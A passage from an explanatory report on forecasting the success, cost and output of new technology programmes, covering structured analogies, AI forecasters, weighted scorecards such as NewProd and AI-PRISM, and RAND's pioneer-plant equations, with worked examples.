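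The order of the tasks is a more serious problem. The same pool of students worked unaided first, used analogies two days later and met in groups a week after the start. By then they had considered the mission twice and could have discussed it in between. The groups also had laptops, an internet connection and far more time, and might have identified the mission. Green and Armstrong's questionnaire included a question about recognition, but the questionnaire for the analogies task did not. It also contained a completed sample analogy, the Apollo Moon landings, with a similarity of 8 and an outcome in the 41–60% band, which may have drawn some students towards the wrong answer.

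The experiment's main limitation, however many students took part, is that it tested the method on only one mission, which had a fairly good outcome. A method that made everyone a little more optimistic would have looked just as accurate. To measure how well the method distinguishes successes from failures, the researchers would have needed a set of missions that included failures.

Litsiou's thesis adds a second case, a large recreational facility in the centre of a major city, with questions about its budget, duration and benefits. Groups again did best, followed by Delphi, analogies and unaided judgement. But the students again used several methods one after another on the same project, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

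Green and Armstrong had found no benefit from working together. Experts who worked alone were right 44% of the time, compared with 42% for those who consulted others. Their experts could consult however they liked, whereas members of the later groups wrote down their own analogies before sharing them. This difference may explain why the results differ, but no one has tested it. A forecaster who wants a meeting can collect and keep the individual forms first, then check after the programme ends whether the discussion improved or worsened the forecast.

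### AI systems as forecasters and suppliers of analogies

If human experts can recall only about one analogy each, AI models are an obvious source of more. They have also become good forecasters very quickly. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The latest difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake the professionals by mid-2027, which now looks cautious.

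Other comparisons give similar results. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, rated models about level with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate forecasts. In September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a contest open to people and machines. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

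Forecasters in these contests mostly answer questions about events a few months away. Budgets, governments and technical plans have more time to change over an eight-year programme, so a good record on such questions is only indirect evidence that someone can forecast the programme's outcome.

It is hard to say how much of the bots' success comes from analogies. Robert de Neufville, who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, argues in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the bots' main advantage is thoroughness. People often use judgement because proper analysis would take too long, while an AI agent can base almost every part of a forecast on explicit historical base rates. He adds that agents sometimes misapply probability and are too confident in their reasoning.

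Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues tested analogies directly in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025). They asked four models from 2024 the same 100 yes-or-no questions, using a plain prompt and 37 variations. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23.

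Prompting the model to reason by analogy improved the score by 0.002, a negligible amount. Telling it to start from the historical frequency of similar events improved the score by 0.011, though this could also have been chance. Asking for Bayesian reasoning, a formal way of updating probabilities, worsened the score by 0.030.

This is weak evidence against using AI for structured analogies. The models are now old, and adding an instruction to a prompt is a much smaller change than having one system list cases, another rate them and a fixed rule produce the forecast. Many of the questions were also poorly suited to analogies, such as whether the temperature at a French airport would be higher in a week.

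For the tidal array, a model could search sources in several languages for marine energy programmes and draw up a far longer list than any engineer could. The model would have no first-hand experience of the programmes, and well-documented ones would probably dominate the list, so the forecaster would still have to check the list against the old budgets. She could also remove the outcomes before anyone rates the similarities, so that knowing how a programme ended does not affect the ratings.

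Testing such a system on past programmes is difficult because a model asked to forecast a tidal programme from 1995 may have been trained on accounts of its failure, in which case an accurate forecast is not evidence of forecasting skill. Schoenegger and colleagues avoided this by using questions whose answers became known after the models' training data ended. The forecaster could do the same by taking an older model, turning off its internet access, and asking it about programmes that finished after its training data ended. The older model would forecast less accurately than current ones, but she would not have to wait eight years for the results.

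## Choosing and weighting the good and bad factors

To choose among plausible factors, the tidal forecaster has to compare past programmes that succeeded with ones that failed. Her five factors sound sensible, but so would "the agency has an experienced director" or "the turbines are small enough to tow". A list of past programmes and their outcomes, whether from budget records or experts' memories, doesn't by itself show which features mattered.

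She needs both successes and failures. If she studied only successes and found that 90% had an experienced director, she would not know whether 90% of the failures had one too. Much early research on new products covered only successes. In *New Product Entry Success*, Green (1996, not Armstrong's co-author) credits a study called Project SAPPHO with changing this in the early 1970s. Its researchers compared 43 pairs of innovations. Each pair consisted of a commercial success and a failure in the same market, so an easier market could not explain why one did better. The successful innovators understood their users' needs better, put more effort into marketing and made better use of outside technology.

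The SAPPHO researchers compared the pairs on 122 variables, which is a lot for 43 pairs. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about six of those variables would probably have passed by chance even if none was related to success. A forecaster who searches widely for factors therefore needs held-out cases to check the ones she finds.

### Ratings made after the outcome

Most studies of this kind ask managers to rate a project after they know how it ended. The Stanford Innovation Project, which studied high-technology products, found that the most important factor was an excellent research and development organisation. That factor included whether the development process "was well planned". A manager will probably remember a good plan if the product sold well, but might remember the plan's gaps if it flopped. This hindsight bias can make a factor with no predictive value seem important.

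Suppose good leadership made no difference to the 40 past energy programmes, and half of the 16 successes and half of the 24 failures were well led. The raters, knowing the outcomes, upgrade four of the badly led successes and downgrade four of the well-led failures. Now 12 of the 16 successes (75%) are rated as well led, against 8 of the 24 failures (33%). Regression would give leadership a large weight, and the scorecard would then fail on new programmes, because their raters can't know the outcomes.

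Green criticised the best-known screening models for relying on managers' memories of projects up to five years old. He asked managers to rate each product twice, once as things had stood when the company first screened the idea and once as they stood about a year after launch. His published counts correspond to 190 successes and 70 failures. A model fitted to the ratings for the screening stage correctly classified 30 of the 70 failures, and one fitted to the post-launch ratings correctly classified 40. Their overall accuracy was 81% and 84% respectively, compared with 73% for calling every product a success.

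The order of the factors also changed. Product superiority ranked last in the first-screening model and higher in the later one. That makes sense, because a company often learns whether its product is better than its rivals' only when customers compare them. Yet Cooper and Kleinschmidt, in *New Products*, found superiority to be the most important factor across 203 products. It may well be the main cause of success but of little use for forecasting before the product exists.

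Green's managers gave both sets of ratings after the outcome, so hindsight probably affected the "early" ones too. The true gap between what people can see at the start and what they see afterwards could be wider than he found.

The best way to keep hindsight out of the ratings is to rate past programmes from documents written before anyone knew the result, and to hide the result from the raters. This is easier for factors that can be checked against records. For example, a dated test log can show whether a prototype had run at sea by the day the government approved the money. Because no document can settle whether a team was "strong", the forecaster should drop that factor or replace it with a checkable one, such as whether the chief engineer had built a turbine before.

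### Three ways to combine the ratings

Suppose the forecaster keeps her five original factors and has rated the 40 past programmes without knowing how they ended. She can combine the ratings in three ways. The first is to fit the weights by regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that bring the total scores closest to the actual outcomes. The RAND Corporation also used regression to derive its equations for first-of-a-kind industrial plants. Suppose the fitted weights happen to match the ones she made up for the tidal array. The second way is to ignore the fitted weights and count every factor equally. The third is a veto rule, under which she forecasts failure if there is no working prototype or if most components are untried, and otherwise uses the fitted total.

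The table applies all three to four invented programmes. For the two totals, anything above zero is a forecast of success.

| Factor (fitted weight) | Geothermal plant | Tidal array | Hydrogen store | Floating wind farm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prototype has run (3) | +1 | +1 | -1 | +1 |
| One body controls money and design (2) | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| A buyer has committed (2) | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
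| Most components work elsewhere (3) | 0 | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| Political support should last (1) | +1 | -1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Total, fitted weights** | +8 | +1 | -1 | +5 |
| **Total, equal weights** | +4 | 0 | +1 | +3 |
| **Veto** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three methods forecast success for the geothermal plant, but they disagree about the other programmes. The tidal array passes only with fitted weights, because they count its prototype three times as heavily as its shaky political support. The hydrogen store passes only with equal weights, because its buyer, single controlling body and political support then outweigh two serious technical problems.

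The floating wind farm is the hardest case because both totals are comfortably positive, but the veto still forecasts failure since most of the components are untried. Adding up the factors gives the better forecast if engineers can usually fix an untried component with more time and money, because a strong programme can absorb the problem. But if one bad component stops the whole farm, political support can't make up for it, and the veto is the better method. To decide between them, the forecaster can check in her past cases whether programmes with untried components but good ratings elsewhere mostly failed.

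A veto is also very sensitive to rating mistakes, because one wrong rating can decide the forecast, whereas in a sum it moves the total only a little. If a scorecard has eight factors with a veto on each, and raters wrongly give a factor a fatal rating 5% of the time, they will reject about a third of good programmes (1 − 0.95^8 = 34%). It makes sense to keep vetoes for the few factors that can plausibly make a programme fail on their own.

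### NewProd

Cooper (1981), in *An empirically derived new product project selection model*, built NewProd from ratings of 195 actual projects on the questions companies typically ask when they screen ideas. Many of the questions overlapped. A product with unique features, for example, also tends to get high marks for quality. Cooper reduced the questions to thirteen broader dimensions and then used regression to predict success from them. Eight dimensions appear in the final equation, which Green reproduces:

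| Dimension | Weight | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Product superiority | 1.74 | Yes |
| Fit with the company's overall resources | 1.14 | Yes |
| Market need, growth and size | 0.80 | Yes |
| Economic advantage to the user | 0.72 | Yes |
| Newness to the firm | -0.35 | No |
| Fit with the company's technical resources | 0.34 | No |
| Competitiveness of the market | -0.30 | No |
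| Custom-made or specialised product | -0.23 | No |

The last column shows which weights pass the usual 5% significance test, based on the published statistics. Half of the weights could plausibly be zero, even with 195 projects.

Cooper tested the model by the split-half method, fitting the weights on one half of the projects, predicting the outcomes of the other half, and then swapping the halves. The model classified 84% of the projects correctly. A related version was also right 84% of the time. Green's figures for that version correspond to 102 successful projects and 93 failures, so always guessing "success" would have been right only 52% of the time.

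*The NewProd System* (Cooper, 1992) reported accuracy of 73% to 84% in later tests in North America and Europe. Green lists the individual results as 73% for 179 new North American projects, 80% for 60 projects at Procter & Gamble and 84% for 19 Dutch projects. The lowest figure comes from by far the largest test, and some decline is normal when a model is tested on cases that were not used to build it.

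These are respectable results, but split-half testing cannot detect hindsight bias. If managers rated all 195 projects after the outcome, both halves contained the same bias, and weights fitted to it in one half would have worked in the other. Later tests on finished products have the same weakness.

The chance that a project passed by the model will succeed also depends on the mix of successes and failures. The sister model passed 89% of successes and 22% of failures. In a sample that is about half successes, most of the projects it passes are good ones. Companies may face much worse odds. *AI-PRISM* (Cooper, 2025) cites a survey in which almost 80% of approved projects failed commercially or were cancelled. If 20 projects in 100 will succeed, a model with the same error rates passes about 18 of them and about 17 of the 80 failures. A project that passes then has only about an even chance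 of success. That is still far better than one in five, but probably worse than a reader would expect from a model described as "84% accurate".

### The Dutch test and its thresholds

NewProd is also less precise about any single project than its 84% accuracy might suggest. The equation accounts for 42% of the variation in how successful the products were, and its typical error is 2.73 points on Cooper's success scale. Predicting the average for every product would give a typical error of about 3.5 points, so the equation removes only around a fifth of the error. This is enough to classify most products correctly as successes or failures when many of them are far from the dividing line, but it doesn't help much with products near it.

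*A Dutch test with the NewProd-Model* (Bronnenberg and van Engelen, 1988) applied Cooper's method in the Netherlands to 19 products already on the market, 9 clear successes and 10 clear failures. The model classified 16 of the 19 (84%) correctly, the same rate as in Canada. But the results varied so much that Bronnenberg and van Engelen would rely on a prediction for an individual project only if the prediction was clear-cut.

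They blamed adding up the scores, because a sum makes no allowance for one factor that could cause failure by itself. So they set a threshold for each factor and forecast failure for any project that fell below any one of them. With this veto rule, the model classified 18 of the 19 correctly, or 95%.

The improvement from 84% to 95% came from getting two more projects right, 18 of 19 instead of 16. With so few cases, a model that gets 18 right could plausibly have a long-run accuracy anywhere from 74% to nearly 100%, and for 16 right the range is 60% to 97%. These ranges overlap too much for the test to show that the thresholds helped.

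Thresholds that work on cases with known outcomes are also easy to find. Adding a veto can only turn a forecast of success into a forecast of failure. If the original model had wrongly passed two or three failures, the researchers needed only to find a low rating that those products had and the successes lacked. With several factors to search and only nine successes to avoid, such a rating may exist by chance. Using only clear successes and clear failures made the test easier still, because it left out the middling products, which are harder for a screening model to classify.

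Bronnenberg and van Engelen scored nine more projects that had not yet reached the market and planned to compare the forecasts with the outcomes. Nine is a small sample, but hindsight could not have affected those ratings.

### The case for equal weights

Because fitted weights are so uncertain, a forecaster might do as well with equal weights. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in the 1970s that people are good at picking out which factors matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them in their heads. A simple sum can combine them instead, and Dawes held that the exact weights make surprisingly little difference. In examples such as predicting students' grades, adding up the factors with equal weights did better than expert judges. Green and Armstrong later used a fixed rule for analogies for much the same reason.

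The tidal scorecard shows why the weights matter so little. Suppose the weights of 3, 2, 2, 3 and 1 are exactly right, and the five factors vary equally and are unrelated to each other. The correlation between the correctly weighted total and the equally weighted one is then the sum of the weights, divided by the square root of the number of factors times the sum of the squared weights:

11 / √(5 × 27) = 0.95

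The two totals rank programmes in nearly the same order, even though the largest weight is three times the smallest. If good ratings tend to go together, as they often do in well-run programmes, the correlation between the totals is even higher.

Using equal weights therefore loses a little accuracy. Fitting the weights by regression can also reduce accuracy, because the fitted weights reflect coincidences in the cases as well as real patterns. If the three programmes with the worst political support succeeded because they happened to have brilliant engineers, regression may give political support a negative weight. This problem, called overfitting, gets worse with fewer cases or more factors.

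A standard formula for the error of regression on new cases gives the number of past programmes needed for fitted weights to beat equal ones. That number is about 60 if the tidal factors explain 42% of the variation in outcomes, as NewProd's did, and about 160 if they explain only 20%. The forecaster has 40, so in either case she should expect better forecasts from equal weights.

Equal weights do badly when one factor matters far more than the rest. With true weights of 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the correlation between the equally weighted and correctly weighted totals falls from 0.95 to 0.61. Equal weights also do badly if the forecaster gets the direction of a factor wrong, because they aren't fitted to data that could correct her. She may also give a factor extra weight without noticing, by counting it more than once. A scorecard with separate questions about the budget's size, the budget's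 security and the treasury's enthusiasm counts money three times.

The evidence on product screening is thin. Jetter and Albar (2013), in *Fast and Frugal Heuristics for New Product Screening*, compared several rules on 52 projects, each rated on up to seven factors, such as profitability and risk. A regression with all seven factors classified 42 projects correctly. A simple tally, which added points for good ratings and subtracted them for poor ones, got 40. A rule that used four factors and rejected a project with two poor or missing ratings got 36. A rule that classified each project by its first clearly good or bad rating, starting with profitability, got 29, including 19 of the 21 successes but only 10 of the 31 failures.

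However, Jetter and Albar invented all 52 projects, because companies rarely keep records of the ideas they reject early. They also assigned each project the outcome that seemed plausible from its ratings, and chose at random where either outcome was plausible. The comparison therefore measures how well each rule reproduces their idea of a promising project. They say it cannot identify the best method for predicting real success.

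Even as an exercise, the comparison is biased towards regression, because the regression was tested on the same projects used to fit it. The fitted weight for an attractive market is also, oddly, negative, so a growing market lowers a project's predicted chance of success. The published fit statistics correspond to a sample of about 103 projects, twice the stated number. For evidence from real cases, Jetter and Albar cite a study of experts' forecasts for new ventures, based on a Canadian inventors' programme, in which a simple rule with equal weights beat statistically optimal weights.

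### When more factors make forecasts worse

Adding a useless factor makes forecasts worse when the number of cases is limited. Regression will give the factor some weight by accident, and that weight adds noise to every later forecast. The weight could be relied on to be near zero only if the number of cases were unlimited. Useless factors also do harm under equal weights. If the forecaster adds twenty irrelevant factors to her five good ones and counts all 25 equally, the correlation between her total and the ideal total falls from 0.95 to 0.42.

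In one large study, adding more factors made the predictions worse. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used records of 1.7 million electronic components to follow 204 technical capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. They tried to predict the years in which the best products on sale would improve by more than about 26%. Their basic model had four factors, all from the capability's own history, such as the time since its last big advance. A larger model added twenty more, including the number of products on sale and the competition between manufacturers.

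M'Hamdi and Jeong tested both models on each year from 2005 to 2023, using only earlier years to fit the weights. The twenty extra factors worsened discrimination in 15 of the 19 years, and the share of pairs ranked correctly fell by an average of 4.2 percentage points (95% interval 1.5 to 7.4). The worst year was 2009, which had only four advances to predict, but there was still an average loss when they left that year out. A more flexible statistical method gave much the same result.

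The larger model was also less well calibrated than the smaller one. When it gave a chance of between 30% and 40%, an advance followed only 10% of the time. Advances happened in about 11% of all cases, so these higher forecasts contained no useful information. The smaller model had a Brier score of 0.098, but a forecaster who knew the overall rate in advance and answered "11%" every time would have scored slightly better.

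This study concerns components on sale, and a programme to build something for the first time may behave differently. The extra factors may also have been poor choices. M'Hamdi and Jeong had no data on prices or quantities sold, which might have revealed where demand was pushing manufacturers to improve. The result means that a plausible reason for including a factor is not enough, even with more than 2,000 observations, but not that four factors are always better than 24. The tidal forecaster has 40 observations, and should add a sixth factor only if it improves her forecasts for programmes she left out of the fitting.

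### A scorecard drafted by an AI model

Cooper returned to the problem in 2025. He asked Perplexity Pro, a service that combines language models with web search, to review the published research on why new products succeed or fail and build a predictive model from it. The resulting scorecard, PRISM, has seven main factors and 20 more detailed questions. The AI also estimated the weights and wrote the formula that turns the scores into a probability of success.

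PRISM's weights summarise what earlier researchers concluded, rather than being fitted to a set of projects as NewProd's were. If those researchers relied on ratings made after the outcome, the weights probably have the same bias. However, a summary of many studies is less likely to reflect chance features of one sample.

In the version called AI-PRISM, the AI also does the scoring. Cooper tried it on 13 real but disguised projects. For each one, Perplexity read a short description, searched online for information about the market and the technology, and answered the 20 questions on a scale from 0 to 10. In early trials it relied too heavily on the project team's own summary, so Cooper rewrote the instructions to make it look beyond that summary.

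He then ran the AI ten times on each project and compared its scores with those of six to nine managers. The AI's scores varied less than half as much as the managers', which Cooper takes as a sign that it may be more reliable. But he compared one system answering ten times with several people answering once each. A single manager who scored the same project ten times would probably be fairly consistent too, and those scores could still all be wrong.

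To check validity, Cooper gave the same task to DeepSeek, a Chinese model available through the same service. The two systems' average predictions for the 13 projects had an R² of 97%, compared with around 30% between the AI's scores and the managers'. From this he cautiously concluded that AI-PRISM predicts success better than managers do.

The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because Cooper reports no comparison with what happened to the products. Both AI systems used the same scorecard and project descriptions, and probably found many of the same web pages, so they could easily have made the same mistakes. Their disagreement with the managers shows that at least one side was often wrong, but not which. Cooper's journal article on the system, *A New AI Model Shows Promise in Predicting New Product Success*, appeared in summer 2025, and its summary describes AI-PRISM as still in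 its early stages.

An untested probability can lead to costly mistakes, because Cooper recommends using it to value projects. He averages the AI's estimate with the managers', multiplies the result by the present value of the project's future earnings, and subtracts the costs of development and launch. A product that would earn $100 million and cost $30 million to develop and launch has an expected value of $30 million at a 60% chance of success, but −$5 million at 25%. If two AI systems agreed on 60%, the investment would look safe, but the company could confirm this only with a record of how earlier projects with a 60% score turned out.

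## A scoring equation for first-of-a-kind industrial plants

AI-PRISM has no record of how its forecasts compare with outcomes, but such a record exists for chemical plants. In the late 1970s, the estimated costs of plants that would make liquid fuel from coal and oil shale kept rising. The US Department of Energy, which was preparing to support such plants, paid the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, to find out why. In *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies*, Merrow, Chapel and Worthing (1979) found that estimates for weapons, public works and energy plants went wrong for similar reasons, including new technology and vague designs. The next step was to measure how much each reason mattered, but companies had built too few synthetic-fuel plants for a statistical analysis.

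*Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) covers 44 process plants that 34 companies had built in the United States and Canada. Most were "pioneer" plants, which used some technology for the first time at commercial scale, and a few were standard plants included as a baseline. The Pioneer Plants Study, as it is known, produced two equations, one for the error in a plant's cost estimate and one for how well the plant runs.

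### Two ways a plant can disappoint

The first outcome is the estimated cost divided by the final cost, so a ratio of 0.5 means the plant cost twice its estimate. Merrow and colleagues first removed the effects of events that an estimator could not have foreseen, such as unexpected inflation, new regulations and strikes. They also adjusted for owners' changes to what the plant should make or how much. They did not adjust for design changes needed to make the plant work, because those are a normal result of trying something new.

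The dataset contained 106 usable cost estimates for 40 of the plants. The ratio of estimated to final cost averaged 0.49 for the seven earliest estimates, made at the research stage, and 0.93 for the 24 latest, made when the design was nearly complete. Companies typically expected early estimates to be within about 40% of the final cost, with errors in both directions, but most of the actual errors were underestimates.

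Across all 106 estimates in the study, the average ratio of estimated to final cost was 0.78, which corresponds to a final cost about 28% above the estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues later cited the study as evidence of over-optimism, writing that the plants cost more than twice their initial estimates, but that is true on average only of the seven earliest estimates.

The second outcome is a plant's average output in months 7 to 12 after start-up, as a percentage of the output it was designed for. Waiting six months leaves time for ordinary repairs. Companies usually assumed 85% to 95%. The 43 plants with output data averaged 72%, and 22 fell below 85%.

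### The cost equation

The equation for the cost ratio is:

estimated cost ÷ final cost = 1.122 − 0.00297N − 0.02125I − 0.01137C + 0.00111V − 0.04011D

If the process is still in research and development, the last weight is 0.06361 instead of 0.04011.

Horvath's *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual* (1983) explains where to find the information for both equations and applies them to one facility. The example below follows the same procedure for an invented plant. A company plans to turn wood waste into jet fuel, estimates the cost at $500 million, and has already run a large pilot plant.

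| Factor | Rating | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 1.122 |
| N: percentage of the estimated cost that goes on technology new to commercial use | 40 | −0.119 |
| I: trouble with impurities during development, from 0 (none) to 5 (major) | 3 | −0.064 |
| C: number of linked process steps | 6 | −0.068 |
| V: percentage of three items that the estimate includes (land, initial stocks and parts, staff before opening) | 33 | +0.037 |
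| D: project definition, from 2 (complete) to 8 (none) | 5 | −0.201 |
| **Predicted ratio** | | **0.707** |

Project definition is the sum of two ratings. The first is the stage of the engineering work, from 1 (finished) to 4 (a rough screening study). The second is the average quality, also from 1 to 4, of the site information in four areas: layout, soil and water, environmental requirements, and health and safety. The jet-fuel company has done a limited design study, which scores 3, and preliminary work in all four areas, which scores 2.

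Dividing $500 million by 0.707 gives a forecast of $707 million. The equation's typical error is 0.083, so a reasonable range is about $630 million to $800 million. If the process were still in the laboratory, the ratio would fall to 0.59 and the forecast would rise to $848 million.

The equation is most useful for comparing plants at different stages. Suppose a rival offers a plant with six proven steps for $600 million. It has had little trouble with impurities (I = 1), its site and design are better defined (D = 3), and its estimate includes the same one of the three items. Its predicted ratio is 0.949, which gives a predicted cost of $632 million. The rival's estimate is $100 million higher than the first plant's, but its predicted cost is $75 million lower. Merrow and colleagues warn that ordinary estimates favour advanced and poorly defined technologies in this way, because the problems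 that will raise their costs have yet to appear.

### The performance equation

The second equation predicts output as a percentage of design capacity:

output = 85.77 − 9.69S + 0.33B − 4.12W − 17.91K

B concerns the heat and mass balance equations, which engineers use to track the energy and material entering and leaving each step and to size the equipment. If another commercial plant has run the same steps, engineers can use its data. Otherwise they must rely on theory or assumptions.

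| Factor | Rating | Effect on output (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 85.8 |
| S: number of steps new to commercial use | 2 | −19.4 |
| B: percentage of balance equations based on data from earlier plants | 30 | +9.9 |
| W: trouble with waste handling during development, from 0 to 5 | 3 | −12.4 |
| K: 1 if the plant mainly processes solids, otherwise 0 | 1 | −17.9 |
| **Predicted output** | | **46.0** |

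The jet-fuel plant would therefore produce less than half of its design output. If the company had assumed 90%, it would have paid $707 million instead of $500 million and produced about half the fuel it expected, so its capital cost per litre in that period would be about 2.8 times what it had planned.

Replacing one of the two new steps with a proven one raises predicted output from 46% to 56% if nothing else changes, but in practice other factors would change too. If the replacement cut the share of cost in new technology from 40% to 20%, the predicted cost would fall to $652 million. If it also raised the share of known balance equations from 30% to 60%, predicted output would reach 66%.

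The equation is less reliable for extreme cases. It predicts that a gas plant with no new steps, complete data and no waste problems would produce 119% of its design capacity, but the study's nine plants with no new steps averaged 94%.

### How well the equations fit

The cost equation explains 83% of the variance in the ratio, partly because late estimates are more accurate than early ones. The published averages imply that the stage of the estimate alone would explain about 42%, with a typical error of 0.15. The full equation cuts that error almost in half.

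The performance equation explains 90% of the variance in output, and its typical error is 9.3 percentage points. If the factors really explain this much, 43 plants are enough for fitted weights to predict better than equal weights.

Merrow and colleagues did not test either equation on held-out plants. They had more than 400 items of information on each plant and tried many combinations, so some of the fit is probably luck. For example, the measure of what an estimate includes uses three items from a checklist of more than 20, and none of the others helped. That measure may also carry weight simply because an estimate that leaves out land will fall short of a final cost that includes it. The 106 cost estimates are weaker evidence than 106 independent ones would be, because they come from only 40 plants and estimates for the same plant are likely to have similar errors.

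The ratings came from the companies, which spent an average of six months and $10,000 per plant assembling the data. Engineers can count process steps from a diagram, so knowing the outcome should have little effect on the count. The ratings for impurities and waste are more open to hindsight bias because engineers gave them after the plants were running, an average of 6.6 years after construction ended.

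When Merrow and colleagues used the rating scales on projects still in development, engineers rarely disagreed by more than one point. This suggests the scales are consistent, but it doesn't show that the original ratings were free of hindsight. Better evidence is that most of the performance result holds without the waste ratings. An equation with only the number of new steps and the share of known balance equations still explains 80% of the variance in output, although its typical error is 13.7 points instead of 9.3.

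### What mattered and what did not

The number of new steps predicted output better than the share of the budget spent on them. This makes sense when each step feeds the next, because a cheap step can stop production as easily as an expensive one. The share of the budget was the better predictor of cost.

The 15 plants in the sample that processed solids averaged 49% of design capacity, compared with 84% for the 28 that processed liquids or gases. In the equation, processing solids accounts for about 18 points of this 35-point gap. Most of the rest comes from missing data, since only 26% of the solids plants' balance equations came from earlier plants, compared with 69% for the others.

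Several seemingly important factors made little or no measurable difference. Neither a plant's capacity nor its total cost was related to its output. Having more steps made costs slightly harder to estimate but did not reduce output once the equation accounted for the number of new steps, which suggests that proven steps seldom cause serious failures. Merrow and colleagues had expected trouble when companies connected proven steps in a new way, but including this factor did not improve the forecasts. Performance also did not improve over the years.

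They also found no relationship between outcomes and the kind of pilot plant a company had built, although missing data weakened this test. They concluded that only commercial use makes a technology "known", and that a demonstration should use equipment of the same size as the later commercial plant. The tidal forecaster gives three points to any prototype that has run at sea, but a small prototype may therefore deserve fewer points than a full-sized one.

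On average, estimates were 27% below the final cost. Outside events, including the inflation and regulation that managers often blamed, together caused only about a quarter of that gap. Regulation raised costs in the 1970s, but estimators had mostly allowed for the increase.

### Whose plants these were

The sample contains only plants that companies finished, so the data have survivorship bias and the equations cannot estimate the chance of cancellation. The jet-fuel company's $707 million is therefore a forecast of the plant's cost if the company completes it.

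The companies also volunteered and made the final choice of plants. RAND asked them not to pick a plant only because it had gone far off its forecast, but a company could still leave out an embarrassing one. Some declined because their records were poor or too sensitive to share. If the worst pioneer plants are missing, the equations probably make new technology look safer than it is.

In some cases managers had rejected a cost estimate as too high and sent it back for reduction, which usually moved it even further from the final cost. Merrow and colleagues dropped these estimates from the analysis, so the cost equation, unlike an uplift, does not allow for this kind of pressure.

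A successful equation can also change the estimates it is meant to correct. By 1981 some companies had begun adding allowances based on the study to their estimates, so applying the equation to those estimates would correct for the same problem twice. Merrow and colleagues advised evaluators to ask what each allowance was for, and companies to fit similar equations to their own past projects.

All the plants turned materials into products in a continuous process, so the weights may not apply to other industries. Hess, Merrow and Pei (1987), in *An Application of the Pioneer Plants Study Methodology*, tried the equations on a proposed power station that would generate electricity by passing a hot, electrically conducting gas through a magnetic field. They found the results reasonable but wanted data from four to six power-plant projects, and more statistical work, before applying the equations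 widely to advanced power stations. A tidal array is even less like a chemical plant. It has no impurities to remove and no solid feedstock, so the forecaster could borrow the idea of counting untried components but not the weight of 9.69 points for each.

### Fifty-two megaprojects

*Understanding the Outcomes of Mega-Projects* (Merrow, McDonnell and Arguden, 1988) extended RAND's work to 52 civilian projects costing from $500 million to more than $10 billion in 1984 dollars. Much like the earlier study, it advises sponsors to question whether new technology, construction techniques or design approaches are essential to the project's purpose.

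Their advice on institutions goes beyond the 1981 equation, in which project definition covers environmental and safety rules but not politics. They told sponsors to include cultural, linguistic, legal and especially political factors when defining a project, and to train managers to pay as much attention to the institutions around a project as to its internal organisation.

The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The 1981 study subtracted the cost of unexpected regulation before fitting the equation, so the weights could not reflect that cost. A private chemical plant, often built next to the company's existing one, may also face less political trouble than a multibillion-dollar project. Keeping a factor for political support seems sensible for a large public programme, but the 1988 recommendations do not include a weight for it.

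### Later uses

Cost engineers still use models derived from the RAND cost equation. AACE International, their professional association, includes one in its guidance on setting contingency budgets, and Hollmann (2017) notes that the guidance comes with working spreadsheets. He combines such models with separate estimates of project-specific risks.

Official ranges have also become lopsided, as RAND's data suggested they should be. For the earliest class of estimate, the *Cost Estimate Classification Matrix for the Process Industries* (2021) puts the low end of the range 20% to 50% below the estimate and the high end 30% to 100% above it. The plants in RAND's seven earliest estimates cost about twice as much as estimated on average, which would be at the very top of even this range.

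One recent application is to aviation fuel. *Cumulative Impact of Federal and State Policy on Minimum Selling Price* (2022) compares mature and pioneer plants that make jet fuel from crops, waste and other sources. Citing the RAND study, it raises the pioneer plants' capital costs by a cost-growth factor and lowers their initial output. It then assumes that output grows by 20% a year until the plant reaches full capacity.

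That last assumption looks too hopeful. Merrow and colleagues thought a plant that still ran badly after 12 months was very unlikely to improve much without expensive rebuilding, though many of their plants had no data beyond the first year. Some owners of the worst plants permanently lowered the official capacity. A steady climb from 46% to 100% at the invented jet-fuel plant would therefore probably require spending beyond the $707 million already forecast.

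Pioneer plants can cost far more than mature ones in such studies, but only part of the gap comes from being first. *Australian Sustainable Aviation Fuel Price Heuristics* (Brandt, 2026) estimates the capital needed to make fuel from forest residues by the Fischer–Tropsch process, which turns gas into liquid fuel. A mature plant would need A$8.10 for each litre of annual output, and a pioneer plant A$25.60. But the pioneer plant has only a sixth of the capacity, and small plants cost more per litre. Under a common rule of thumb, which RAND also used, cost rises with capacity to the power of 0.6. Size alone would then raise the figure to about A$16.60, and being first would account for the remaining 54% increase, equivalent to a cost ratio of 0.65. *SAF Rules of Thumb*, from the United Nations aviation agency ICAO, also separates mature and pioneer plants.

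Researchers who estimate the cost of removing carbon dioxide from the air use a related idea. New Energy World describes a study, involving a team at Heriot-Watt University, in which costs rise as the technology moves from the laboratory to the first commercial plant, then slowly fall as companies build more. The researchers say other studies reported low costs because they overlooked the initial rise.

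None of these uses of the RAND approach tests it, because none compares a forecast with the cost or output of a finished plant. The first commercial aviation-fuel plants could be used to test it. Each owner could record the ratings and both forecasts before construction starts, then compare the forecasts with the final cost and with output in months 7 to 12.

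## Turning good and bad points into a probability

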